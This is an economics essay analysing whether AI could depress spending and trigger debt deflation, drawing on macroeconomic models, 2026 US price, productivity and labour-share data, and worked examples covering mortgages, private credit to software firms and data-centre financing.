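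Owners may also find new things to buy. People want only so much artificial light. Its real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and nobody uses 40,000 times as much of it at home. But people spent the money they saved on other things, and Imas points out that earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games. Rich people could pay for longer lives or more personal services, some of which would employ other people. The possibility of new wants is a strong reply to the island story, where owners can want only fish and coconuts, but a weaker reply to Fornaro and Wolf's model, where owners always have more to buy and still prefer to save part of any extra income.

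#### New work for people

Past technologies also created jobs. Farm workers moved to factories and later to services, so wages kept supporting demand. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, some displaced office workers move into other occupations, where demand for labour is strong. The paper does not account for rapid progress in robotics, which could weaken that demand too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research finding that machines have displaced workers faster over the past four decades and that new kinds of work have not always kept pace.

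A labour share close to zero would still be an extreme outcome. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht considers one way it could happen, in which workers still earn wages but income from capital grows without limit. New capital would have to stay profitable enough to attract savings forever, however much capital already existed. Scarcity of land, or of anything else that AI cannot multiply, could prevent this. The argument makes a vanishing labour share less plausible but does not rule out a fall to 45 per cent.

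#### The opposite problem: too little saving

Automation could also harm growth because people save too little. Imas describes a model by Benzell and colleagues in which people save part of their wages when young and live on the savings when old. Software lasts longer as technology improves, so firms need fewer programmers, wages fall, and young people save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting point, while physical capital shrinks by 65 per cent. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off.

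This decline takes generations and does not depend on weak demand. A fall in wages can therefore reduce output without the deflationary pressure in Fornaro and Wolf's model. A remedy that only encouraged people to spend could make the decline worse.

### Transfers, tax cuts and shared ownership

Governments could give workers back some of the income they lose to AI. Fornaro and Wolf propose subsidising employers' wage bills with a tax on owners. In their example, a 5 per cent subsidy would raise the labour share from 57 per cent back to 60 per cent, at a cost of 3 per cent of output. It would also make workers cheaper to employ, so the central bank could keep them in work with less inflation. If the economy were already at full employment, however, workers' extra spending would push up interest rates and reduce investment.

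Part of the money for a transfer to workers could come from changing existing taxes. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, notes that US federal payroll taxes raise about 6 per cent of GDP. The government could cut them and tax consumption instead, so that people who live on capital income would pay more. Total taxes would then have to rise by less than 5 per cent of GDP to fund a transfer of that size.

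But workers pay consumption taxes too. Suppose the government shifts taxes worth 5 per cent of GDP from payrolls to consumption, and workers account for 70 per cent of consumption. They save 5 per cent of GDP in payroll tax but pay 3.5 per cent in consumption tax, so they gain only 1.5 per cent. A payroll tax cut also does nothing for someone who has lost a job. Marginal Revolution accepts that some people without wages would need direct payments, and that individual workers could suffer large losses even if total labour income did not fall.

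In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a transfer of about half a per cent of GDP would raise workers' combined income to what they would have earned without AI, but restoring their old share of income would take 15 per cent. The smaller transfer would protect the average worker's ability to repay debts but leave owners and investors to buy nearly all the extra output.

Imas prefers a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, like the Alaska Permanent Fund. People could not sell their stakes, so a bad decision or an emergency would not leave them without income from either work or capital. Such a fund would support spending and keep money invested, which addresses both too little spending and too little saving. But it would have to be large before wages fell, and governments would need years to build it.

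*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) supports the emphasis on ownership. In its model, automation lowers consumption and the capital stock if a few people own the gains, low-skilled workers lose many tasks and old equipment quickly becomes useless. With broader ownership and larger productivity gains, automation raises both. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two cases. This is suggestive at best, because Bayraktar chose several of the model's most important values to create the scenarios rather than estimating them from data.

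Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not stop firms from automating too much, because people would receive the same payment whether or not a firm laid off workers. They recommend a tax on each automated job instead. In the example with ten firms, a tax of $31.50 would make each firm take the full $35 of lost sales into account. But a basic income would still give people money to spend and repay loans, which matters more for preventing deflation and defaults than whether firms automate exactly the right number of jobs.

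### The crisis stories of early 2026

In early 2026 the investment research firm Citrini published a scenario in which abundant machine intelligence leads to a financial crisis. AI replaces well-paid office workers, who then spend less. Firms with falling sales cut costs by using more AI, and borrowers who had looked safe stop repaying their loans. The essay alarmed many investors. In *On that AI “doom loop”*, Shearing wrote that it needed an answer because so many clients of the consultancy Capital Economics had asked about it and markets had become so volatile. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) developed a similar chain of events into a stress test of how the economy and financial system would cope with very rapid AI adoption.

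A scenario of this kind is a story rather than a forecast, but its assumptions can be compared with the models and with what companies are doing:

- **Firms lay off office workers faster than other employers hire them.** This happens in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. With substantial change, cognitive employment falls by only about 4 per cent by 2030.
- **The people who gain income neither spend nor invest it.** AI companies are currently investing faster than their earnings grow, so this assumption does not fit the boom. It could become true once they have built enough data centres.
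- **Central banks and governments do too little.** Fornaro and Wolf get a slump if the central bank stands still and a boom if it acts in time. The assumption is most plausible if interest rates are already close to their lower bound or if inflation makes the central bank reluctant to cut them.
- **The workers who lose pay owe enough to damage their lenders.** None of the models described here tests this.

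Chen uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for AI output that does not turn into household spending. The phrase is misleading if it suggests that output can keep growing without buyers. GDP counts goods and services that households, companies, governments or foreigners buy, plus unsold stock. If stock piles up, firms soon produce less, and the extra GDP disappears. Output can grow for years while households' share of it shrinks, but only if somebody else buys the rest. A spiral like Citrini's would therefore show up quite early as weak sales and falling investment, rather than as a long GDP boom that households never notice.

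### What happens to debts in these models

Nearly all these models leave out the debts that McWilliams expects to fail.

| | Debts fixed in money | Can total spending fall short? |
|---|---|---|
| Fornaro and Wolf | Owners can trade bonds, but nobody owes anything overall, and workers cannot borrow | Yes |
| BIS | The published account includes no household debt | Yes, over the long run |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | None in the main version | Yes, within one industry |
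| Korinek and colleagues | None | No |
| Imas | None | Yes |
| Bayraktar | None | No, because prices adjust freely |

Bonds have no effect on the results in Fornaro and Wolf's model, because all owners are alike and none wants to borrow from another. Nobody can default during the slump, and falling prices do not make anyone's debts harder to repay. The models therefore support the claim that AI could reduce spending, but they cannot be used to test whether debt deflation would follow.

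If the workers in Fornaro and Wolf's example had debts, the slump could be considerably deeper. Suppose the workers, who earn 60 before AI arrives, owe 120 at fixed interest rates. When their income falls to 53, their debt ratio rises from 2 to about 2.3. Deflation of 1.4 per cent a year then adds about 1.7 a year to the real value of the debt. If lenders refused to let that value grow, workers would have to cut their spending by 1.7 to pay it down, more than twice the shortfall of 0.7 that started the slump. Owners would receive the money and spend only part of it. Eggertsson and Krugman modelled the same process, but their trigger was a sudden limit on credit rather than a fall in workers' pay.

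## What prices, productivity and markets have shown so far

Inflation is well above the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target in the United States, where companies are investing most heavily in AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), consumer prices rose by 3.7 per cent in the year to September and by another 0.4 per cent in October. There is no yearly rate for October because a government shutdown stopped the bureau from collecting prices in the same month of 2025. EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026) adds that the index the Fed uses for its target rose by 3.6 per cent in the year to September.

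Consumer prices rose by 22.0 per cent over the five years to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A debt whose dollar amount has not changed since 2021 has therefore lost about 18 per cent of its real value.

| United States | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation over a year | 2.4% (January 2026) | 3.7% (September 2026) |
| Productivity growth over a year | 1.9% (third quarter of 2025) | about 2.4% (third quarter of 2026) |
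| Growth of real hourly pay over a year | 1.3% (fourth quarter of 2025) | −0.1% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Labour share in business | 53.8% (fourth quarter of 2025) | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |

### How much of the inflation comes from oil?

Oil caused most of the increase in inflation during 2026. The yearly rate rose from 2.4 per cent in January to 3.3 per cent in March and 4.2 per cent in May, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Conflict with Iran disrupted oil supplies after January, and petrol prices jumped by 21.2 per cent in March alone. The bureau attributes nearly three-quarters of that month's rise in consumer prices to petrol. When petrol became cheaper in June, consumer prices overall fell by 0.4 per cent, but they were rising again by July.

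In October petrol cost 37.4 per cent more than a year earlier. Petrol had made up about 3 per cent of household spending before the increase, so the increase added about 1.1 percentage points to inflation. Without it, yearly inflation would have been about 2.6 per cent, close to the January rate.

Prices excluding food and energy have risen at an annual rate of about 3 per cent since March. Some of that increase comes indirectly from oil, because airlines and hauliers pass on their fuel costs. AI may have held these prices down slightly, but a small effect would be hard to detect during an oil shock. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (August 2026) describes disinflation from AI as "possible, not yet evident" and concludes that AI is moderately heating the economy for now.

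Europe shows no sign of AI-driven deflation either. In January 2026, before the oil shock, inflation was 1.7 per cent in the euro area and 3.0 per cent in Britain, and by March it was 2.6 and 3.3 per cent. At the end of 2025, nominal pay was growing by around 4 per cent a year in both, so real pay was rising. The euro area had lower inflation than the United States even though its productivity has grown much more slowly since 2019, so productivity growth is evidently only one of several influences on inflation.

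### Faster productivity growth, but not by much

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The first estimate was 3.6 per cent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. The Productivity Institute, a British research centre, gives the same preliminary figure of 4.9 per cent for productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that growth had slowed to 1.4 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, productivity rose by 2.1 per cent on the Bureau's first estimate, and the later revision implies about 2.4 per cent.

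Productivity growth averaged 2.0 per cent a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2025. Growth has therefore accelerated by about 0.4 percentage points. By the St. Louis Fed's rule of thumb, that would lower inflation by about 0.4 points if nothing else changed, a fifth of the fall needed to bring inflation from 2 per cent to zero.

AI may account for only part of the acceleration. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so the improvement began before most firms used AI. In November economists told Warsh that AI use was "wide but shallow" and that firms, rather than the technology, set the pace of adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

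Weak hiring makes an AI effect more plausible. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, while employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company, had suggested in August that rising output with flatter working hours might be an early sign of AI. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3 per cent that quarter, so the productivity gains came mostly from other industries. This fits a technology that mainly affects office work, but one quarter is too short to establish the cause.

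### Pay is rising in dollars, but the labour share is falling

Real hourly pay fell at an annual rate of 3.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Nominal pay grew at a rate of 2.7 per cent, but consumer prices rose much faster because of the oil shock. Over the year to that quarter, real hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent. It had risen by 1.3 per cent in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the bureau.

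Nominal pay matters more than real pay for repaying existing debts. Labour costs per unit of output rose by 1.4 per cent over the year to the second quarter and output per hour by 2.2 per cent, so nominal pay per hour rose by about 3.6 per cent. A worker with steady hours and a fixed mortgage payment whose pay rose at this rate spent a slightly smaller share of it on the mortgage, although the cost of food and petrol left less to spare.

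The labour share is more worrying. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* covers nonfarm businesses, where the share was a percentage point higher two quarters earlier. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) instead measures pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country. On that measure, 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

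AI did not start this decline. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the labour share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The oil shock probably contributed to the latest drop by raising oil producers' profits.

The labour share falls whenever firms' selling prices rise faster than their labour costs per unit of output. If labour costs per unit rise by 1.4 per cent and selling prices by 3 per cent, a labour share of 53.7 per cent drops to about 52.9 per cent. American firms as a group have raised prices faster than their labour costs per unit have risen, rather than passing lower costs on to buyers as in McWilliams's argument. Workers' share of income has therefore fallen without any deflation.

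### What AI has made cheaper and what it has made dearer

The price of using AI has fallen sharply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* (Maslej and colleagues, 2025) tracks the lowest price of any model that performs at least as well on a standard test as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024.

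Few households buy AI by the token, so this fall hardly affects consumer price indices. OpenAI introduced its standard ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month in 2023 and then improved the product instead of cutting the price. Companies have responded to cheaper tokens by using many more of them, especially for agents, which can take many steps to complete a single request. Total spending on AI can therefore rise even as the price per token falls.

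Building data centres has made other things more expensive. Memory chip makers have moved production towards the kinds that AI needs, leaving fewer chips for ordinary computers and phones. In February 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for standard memory would rise 90 to 95 per cent in a single quarter. The Minneapolis Fed says demand for data centres also raises the cost of construction materials.

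Electricity is a similar case. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available when needed. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26 and $329 for 2026–27. PJM's independent market monitor attributed much of the increase to data centres. Household bills have risen by far less because these payments are only part of them.

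The table shows what American households paid for a few products, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly changes from July to October 2026.

| | Share of household spending | Change in price over three months |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and related equipment | 0.32% | +5.8% |
| Software and accessories | 0.03% | −3.3% |
| Internet services | 0.89% | −2.5% |
| Tax preparation and accounting | less than 0.24% | −2.8% |
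| Haircuts and other personal care | 0.67% | +1.0% |
| Electricity | 2.51% | +0.9% |
| Petrol | 4.08% | +14.5% |
| Housing | 35.24% | +1.0% |
| All consumer prices | 100% | +1.4% |

Prices fell for software and accounting, where AI could plausibly have an effect, and rose for haircuts, which AI barely affects. But three months is a short time, the accounting index comes from a small sample, and few Americans pay for tax returns in the autumn. Ordinary competition between providers may have made internet services cheaper. Even if AI caused all three falls, together they lowered the overall index by only about 0.03 per cent.

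A consumer price index can also miss some of what AI makes cheaper. If someone uses a chatbot to check a contract instead of paying a lawyer $300, the index still records what lawyers charge their remaining clients, so the customer's saving may not show up as a fall in prices. But the lawyer has lost $300 of income that could have helped repay a loan.

### How large would the falling prices have to be?

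Suppose products worth 10 per cent of household spending become 20 per cent cheaper in a year. That lowers the average price by 2 per cent. For inflation to stay at 2 per cent, the prices of everything else must rise by:

(2 + 0.10 × 20) ÷ 0.90 = 4.4 per cent

If all other prices rise by only 2 per cent, the price level falls by 0.2 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of spending. In each row, the affected products become 20 per cent cheaper.

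| Share of spending that becomes cheaper | Rise in other prices needed for 2% inflation | Inflation if other prices rise by 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 7% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 4.4% | −0.2% |
| 20% | 7.5% | −2.4% |

The first row is the consumer price index weight of information technology, including computers, phones, software and internet access. The second is the technology sector's share of American consumption, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Even if the price of everything the sector sells to households fell by 20 per cent, there would therefore still be a little inflation. To cause deflation on its own, AI would also have to make large parts of other services, such as health care, education, insurance and finance, much cheaper.

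The same fall would also have less effect if repeated the next year. In the example with a 10 per cent share, if households keep buying the same quantities and overall inflation is 2 per cent, the cheaper products make up only 7.8 per cent of spending by the second year. After another 20 per cent fall, other prices would have to rise by 3.9 per cent, instead of 4.4 per cent, to keep overall inflation at 2 per cent. This is partly why television sets and computers became much cheaper for decades without lowering the price level.

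### Pay and jobs where AI is most useful

Economists can separate the effects of AI from those of the oil shock by comparing occupations or industries that use AI heavily with others in the same economy, since both groups face the same petrol prices. They have made this comparison more often for pay and jobs than for prices. Reliable prices for the most exposed services are hard to find because a law firm or software company sells something slightly different to each client.

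*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time on average. But the study found no effect on earnings or hours, and it could rule out an average effect of more than 1 per cent. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, so the results don't rule out larger effects on pay from today's systems.

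Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. The fall remained after they allowed for events that affected a whole firm. Pay changed much less than employment.

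The two findings are compatible if employers first respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners and leave existing staff's pay unchanged. Average hourly pay would then look healthy even though some people earned nothing. AI may not explain the whole decline in employment among young workers, because technology companies also cut back after overhiring during the pandemic, and higher interest rates discouraged new projects.

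### What bond investors expect

Investors do not expect lasting deflation. The US Treasury sells ordinary bonds, which pay fixed dollar amounts, and inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The difference between their yields, called the break-even rate, is roughly the inflation investors expect. In early 2026, ten-year ordinary bonds yielded about 4.2 per cent and protected ones about 1.9 per cent, so the break-even rate was about 2.3 per cent.

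The break-even rate is an average over ten years, so it would also be 2.3 per cent if investors expected inflation of 4 per cent for five years and 0.6 per cent for the next five. Investors also demand some extra return for the risk of surprise inflation, which raises the rate, but inflation-protected bonds are harder to sell quickly, which lowers it. Still, if most investors expected prices to fall for years, the rate should be well below 2 per cent.

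Lenders set long-term interest rates based on similar expectations, so if AI did cause deflation, it would be unexpected, which is the kind Fisher thought hurt borrowers most.

Short-term interest rates reflect current inflation more than any future effect of AI. *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the Fed left its rate unchanged in late October after raising it in September. The October price figures then made investors more likely to expect another increase in December, according to *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows* (CBS News, 2026).

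#### Why did yields fall after new AI models came out?

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and company bonds fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks.

Expected deflation cannot fully explain the fall in bond yields. If a new AI model had only led investors to expect inflation to be 0.3 percentage points lower, the yield on ordinary bonds would have fallen from, say, 4.2 to 3.9 per cent, while the yield on inflation-protected bonds stayed at 1.9 per cent. Inflation-protected yields fell too, so investors must have been willing to accept a lower real return.

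In Andrews and Farboodi's model, real yields can fall because people expect their consumption to grow more slowly or because an extreme future, either human extinction or near-unlimited plenty, seems less likely. Someone who expects either extreme has little reason to save, so if both become less likely, people save more and accept lower yields. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had used similar reasoning in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023) to argue that long-term real rates should rise if investors took such extremes seriously.

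Slower consumption growth would hurt debtors who need rising incomes to repay their loans, while a smaller chance of extinction would benefit everyone. The yields alone do not show which of these changes investors expected.

Lower yields could also mean that investors expect AI to move income towards rich owners, who save more of it. That would fit Fornaro and Wolf's account of weak spending, but Andrews and Farboodi's model cannot test this explanation because it treats all consumers as a single person.

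The results could also be a coincidence, since there were few major releases in those two years and bond yields moved a great deal for other reasons. For example, when Google announced its first Gemini model in December 2023, yields were already falling because investors expected the Fed to cut rates. The results are therefore weak evidence that investors expect either deflation or a slump.

In early February 2026, shares in software and data companies fell sharply after Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work. Investors evidently thought AI would reduce what these companies could charge or how much they could sell. That judgement concerns only one group of firms, and their customers would gain from lower prices.

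### What firms and economists expect

The best survey of firms found wide use of AI but little effect so far. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives predicted on average that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent.

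If firms passed the whole productivity gain on to buyers, annual inflation would be a little under half a percentage point lower, which is disinflation. But executives can predict what will happen to their own company more easily than how its competitors, customers and suppliers will respond. They also answered before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

Economists generally expect AI to raise productivity, but few expect it to lower inflation much in the near future. In a survey chart that Indeed Hiring Lab published in August, most respondents expected AI to raise American labour productivity "moderately" or "substantially". Neither word specifies a growth rate, so the answers are of little use for forecasting prices.

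In February 2026, the University of Chicago's Clark Center polled 45 economists for the Financial Times in response to Warsh's argument that AI would allow lower interest rates. Nearly 60 per cent expected AI to lower inflation and the natural rate of interest by less than 0.2 percentage points over the following two years, a short period for a technology that most firms had barely begun to use.

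### How fast would output have to grow?

Prices in the United States are still rising, so AI is not causing deflation there now. Inflation is 3.6 per cent on the Fed's measure and productivity is growing by about 2.4 per cent a year, so total spending per hour worked is growing by about 6 per cent a year. If spending kept growing at that rate, prices would fall only if productivity grew by more than 6 per cent a year. If the Fed first slowed spending growth enough to bring inflation back to 2 per cent, prices would fall if productivity growth then rose above 4.4 per cent, unless the Fed cut interest rates to raise spending.

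The current data do not rule out such growth once AI is more widely adopted. Korinek and colleagues' substantial change scenario adds about 2 percentage points to annual output growth up to 2030, which would bring the economy close to the lower threshold. Their extreme scenario goes far beyond both thresholds. Today's inflation does not rule out a later shortage of spending either, because in the models that produce a shortage, an investment boom comes first.

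## Who owes the debts, and whose income is exposed to AI

McWilliams's figure of $353 trillion comes from the Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of banks and other financial firms. Reuters' *Global debt hits record of near $353 trillion* (2026) shows that it was correct for the end of March 2026. The $29 trillion increase took place during 2025, when the total reached $348 trillion, according to Reuters' *Global debt rose to a record $348tn in 2025* (2026). By the middle of 2026 the total was $365.5 trillion. The table uses the IIF's figures from Anadolu Ajansı's *Küresel borçlar 2026'nın ilk yarısında 365 trilyon doları aştı* (2026).

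| Debtor | Debt in mid-2026, trillions of dollars | Share of world GDP | Change in share over a year, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 110.5 | 94.7% | +2.3 |
| Non-financial companies | 105.1 | 89.9% | +0.9 |
| Financial sector | 84.3 | 70.7% | −0.8 |
| Households | 65.7 | 55.8% | −0.5 |

The total counts some borrowing twice. If a bank sells bonds for $100 million and lends the money to home buyers, both the bonds and the mortgages enter the total, but the home buyers' wages ultimately repay both. Excluding the financial sector's debt, the world's debt is about $281 trillion, or 240 per cent of GDP. The IMF's *Global Debt Remains Above 235% of World GDP* (2025) gives a similar figure for governments, households and non-financial companies.

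Global debt has grown in dollars but shrunk relative to income. The IIF's total is about 310 per cent of world GDP, roughly 25 percentage points below its peak in early 2021. The IIF attributes most of this fall to inflation, which raised money incomes, rather than to repayment. Government debt is the exception, and the IMF warned in September that it was close to 100 per cent of world GDP, the highest since the Second World War, according to IANS's *Global debt nears post-war record* (2026).

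### Fixed, floating and inflation-linked debts

Falling prices affect a debt differently depending on its contract. Suppose three borrowers each owe $100,000 at 4 per cent interest, prices fall by 2 per cent, and the central bank cuts its rate by 2 percentage points:

- **Fixed rate:** the borrower still pays $4,000 a year and still owes $100,000.
- **Floating rate:** the yearly interest drops to $2,000, but the borrower still owes $100,000.
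- **Linked to prices:** the sum owed drops to $98,000, and the interest falls slightly with it.

Fisher's theory applies most directly to fixed-rate debts. Most American mortgages have a fixed rate for up to thirty years, although borrowers can often refinance if rates fall. British borrowers usually fix their rate for two to five years, so their payments adjust sooner. Many company loans have floating rates, including nearly all those from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Roughly a quarter of British government debt is linked to prices, compared with only about 7 per cent of US Treasury securities.

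A floating rate protects borrowers from deflation only while the central bank can still cut interest rates. If AI investment pushes rates up instead, these borrowers pay more almost immediately.

### A family with a mortgage

Consider a family that earns 5,000 a month, pays 1,500 on a fixed-rate mortgage and spends the remaining 3,500 on everything else.

| | Before | Prices fall 2%, pay holds | Prices and pay both fall 2% | New job at lower pay, steady prices | New job at lower pay, prices fall 2% |
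|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,900 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Mortgage | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Other spending | 3,500 | 3,430 | 3,430 | 3,500 | 3,430 |
| Left over | 0 | +70 | −30 | −2,000 | −1,930 |

If the family's pay stays the same, deflation leaves it 70 a month better off. If pay falls in line with prices, as McWilliams expects, the family is 30 a month short because its mortgage payment doesn't fall. It could cover that by eating out less. Losing a well-paid job is far more serious, though falling prices would help a little by making food and clothes cheaper.

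To keep paying the mortgage out of the new wage, the family would have to cut its other spending by more than half. Savings of 15,000 would cover the gap for less than eight months. If the family owes 200,000 on a home worth 300,000, it can sell, repay the lender and move somewhere cheaper. But if many families in the same city lose similar jobs and home prices fall by 40 per cent, the sale raises only 180,000 and the lender may lose the remaining 20,000. Lost income could therefore lead to the combination of falling property prices and high private debt that Borio and colleagues found most damaging.

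The best evidence on mortgage defaults also points to income. In *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (2023), the economists Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel linked American mortgages to borrowers' bank accounts and studied people who owed more than their homes were worth. Lost home value alone caused only 6 per cent of the defaults. Events such as a fall in income caused about 70 per cent on their own, and the rest required both.

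### How much do exposed workers owe?

Workers in jobs exposed to AI probably owe more than average. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou and colleagues, estimated that language models could affect more of the tasks in better-paid occupations, and households with higher incomes tend to have larger mortgages. But credit records contain little information on borrowers' occupations, so how much more these workers owe is uncertain. Better-paid workers also tend to have more savings, and a second earner in the family may have a job less exposed to AI, both of which could help them keep up with debt payments.

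A rough calculation shows how much mortgage lenders could lose if AI put many people out of work. American households owe about $13 trillion on mortgages. Suppose workers in cognitive jobs owe 70 per cent of that, and one in five of them loses their job, slightly more than in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Those who lost their jobs would owe about $1.8 trillion. If they defaulted on half of that and lenders recovered 80 per cent of the defaulted debt by selling the homes, lenders would lose about $180 billion. If home prices fell so far that lenders recovered only 60 per cent, the loss would double to about $360 billion.

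American banks together have more than $2 trillion in capital to absorb losses, and they would not bear all the losses themselves because government-backed agencies guarantee roughly two-thirds of mortgage debt. American homes were worth more than three times the mortgages on them in 2025, so many owners who lost their jobs could sell and repay the lender in full. Recent buyers with small deposits are more vulnerable, especially in cities that depend on office work.

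Employment has fallen among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Many of them have student loans but no house to sell. In the United States, the federal government made most of these loans, so defaults would mainly cost taxpayers rather than banks.

### Software companies and private credit

Software companies are a good test of whether cheaper production can ruin a debtor without general deflation. Many sell subscriptions to other businesses, and this steady income attracted lenders. Private equity firms have bought many of them with borrowed money, much of it from private credit funds. If AI lets customers write their own programs or lets new competitors copy a product cheaply, subscription prices may fall while the companies' debts stay the same.

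The table shows a hypothetical company with a floating-rate loan of 180, six times its yearly earnings before interest.

| | When the loan began | Prices fall 15% | Prices fall 15%, AI cuts costs by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Running costs | 70 | 70 | 63 |
| Earnings before interest | 30 | 15 | 22 |
| Interest at 10% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Left over | 12 | −3 | 4 |

A 15 per cent fall in prices halves the company's earnings, so it can no longer pay its interest. If AI also makes its own programmers more productive, the company can still pay, but a rise of 2 percentage points in interest rates would use up nearly all of what remains after interest.

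Even a company that pays its interest can fail when the loan comes due, typically after five to seven years. If new lenders still lend six times earnings, this company can borrow only 132 to repay its debt of 180. Its owners have to find another 48 or hand the company over to the lenders. Lenders who doubt that the product will survive might offer less.

A company can lose half its market value and still repay its debts, so the fall in software shares in February 2026 does not mean that these loans will fail. Companies that store their customers' records or handle payroll may be hard to replace even if code becomes cheap to write.

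Losses on these loans alone would probably be too small to cause a banking crisis. Figures in the BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy* imply that private credit funds had lent about $2.5 trillion worldwide in 2025. By common estimates, around a fifth of private credit goes to software companies, which would be about $500 billion. If a third of those loans failed and lenders recovered half the money, the funds would lose about $83 billion, or a little over 3 per cent of their total lending.

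The funds' investors would bear most of that loss. If a fund lends 100, half of it from its investors and half borrowed from banks, the banks lose nothing until the loans have lost 50. Many investors also cannot withdraw their money on demand, so a fund is less prone to a run than a bank. But banks usually limit how much a fund can owe them relative to the value of its loans, so if those loans lose value, the fund may have to stop lending or sell assets. Other companies that borrow from the same fund might then be unable to renew their loans, even if AI had not harmed their business.

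### The debt behind data centres

Until recently, large technology companies built data centres almost entirely with their own profits. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American ones for the first time spent more on investment than they earned from operations, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. They have borrowed to make up the difference.

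AI companies raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, three times as much as in 2023. That was about 8 per cent of all bonds sold by non-financial companies worldwide, up from 4 per cent. They also owed $200 billion to private credit funds in 2025, up from almost nothing in 2016. Nine very large companies raised half of the bond money, and they plan to invest $4.1 trillion between 2026 and 2030, according to the OECD (2026).

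Some of the borrowing does not appear as debt in the technology companies' own accounts. A typical arrangement works as follows:

1. A technology company and an investment firm set up a separate company.
2. The separate company borrows from bond investors and builds a data centre.
3. The technology company rents the data centre.
4. The rent pays the interest on the bonds.

In 2025, for example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a venture of this kind for a data centre in Louisiana, at a cost of about $27 billion. Meta owns a fifth of the venture and can leave after a few years, but it has promised to compensate investors if the site is then worth too little. Without such a promise, lenders would depend on finding another tenant. According to the New York Fed's blog, technology companies have also signed future leases worth hundreds of billions of dollars that will not appear on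 their balance sheets for years.

Data-centre debt carries a risk that railway bonds did not, because chips become outdated much faster than rails. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which $5 billion is for chips that last five years. Its owner has borrowed $8 billion at 7 per cent, so the yearly interest is $560 million, and replacing the chips costs $1 billion a year on average. If the centre takes in $2.5 billion a year and costs $700 million to run, the owner can pay for both. If the price of computing falls by 20 per cent, the owner can still pay the interest but can no longer put aside enough to replace the chips. If it falls by half, the owner cannot fully pay even the interest from the centre's income.

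Companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet could cover losses like these from their other businesses. Smaller operators that rent computing power to a few AI companies are more likely to fail, and some of those AI companies are themselves losing money. A long lease at a fixed rent protects the operator from a fall in the price of computing, but only if the tenant stays in business.

#### What central banks are worried about

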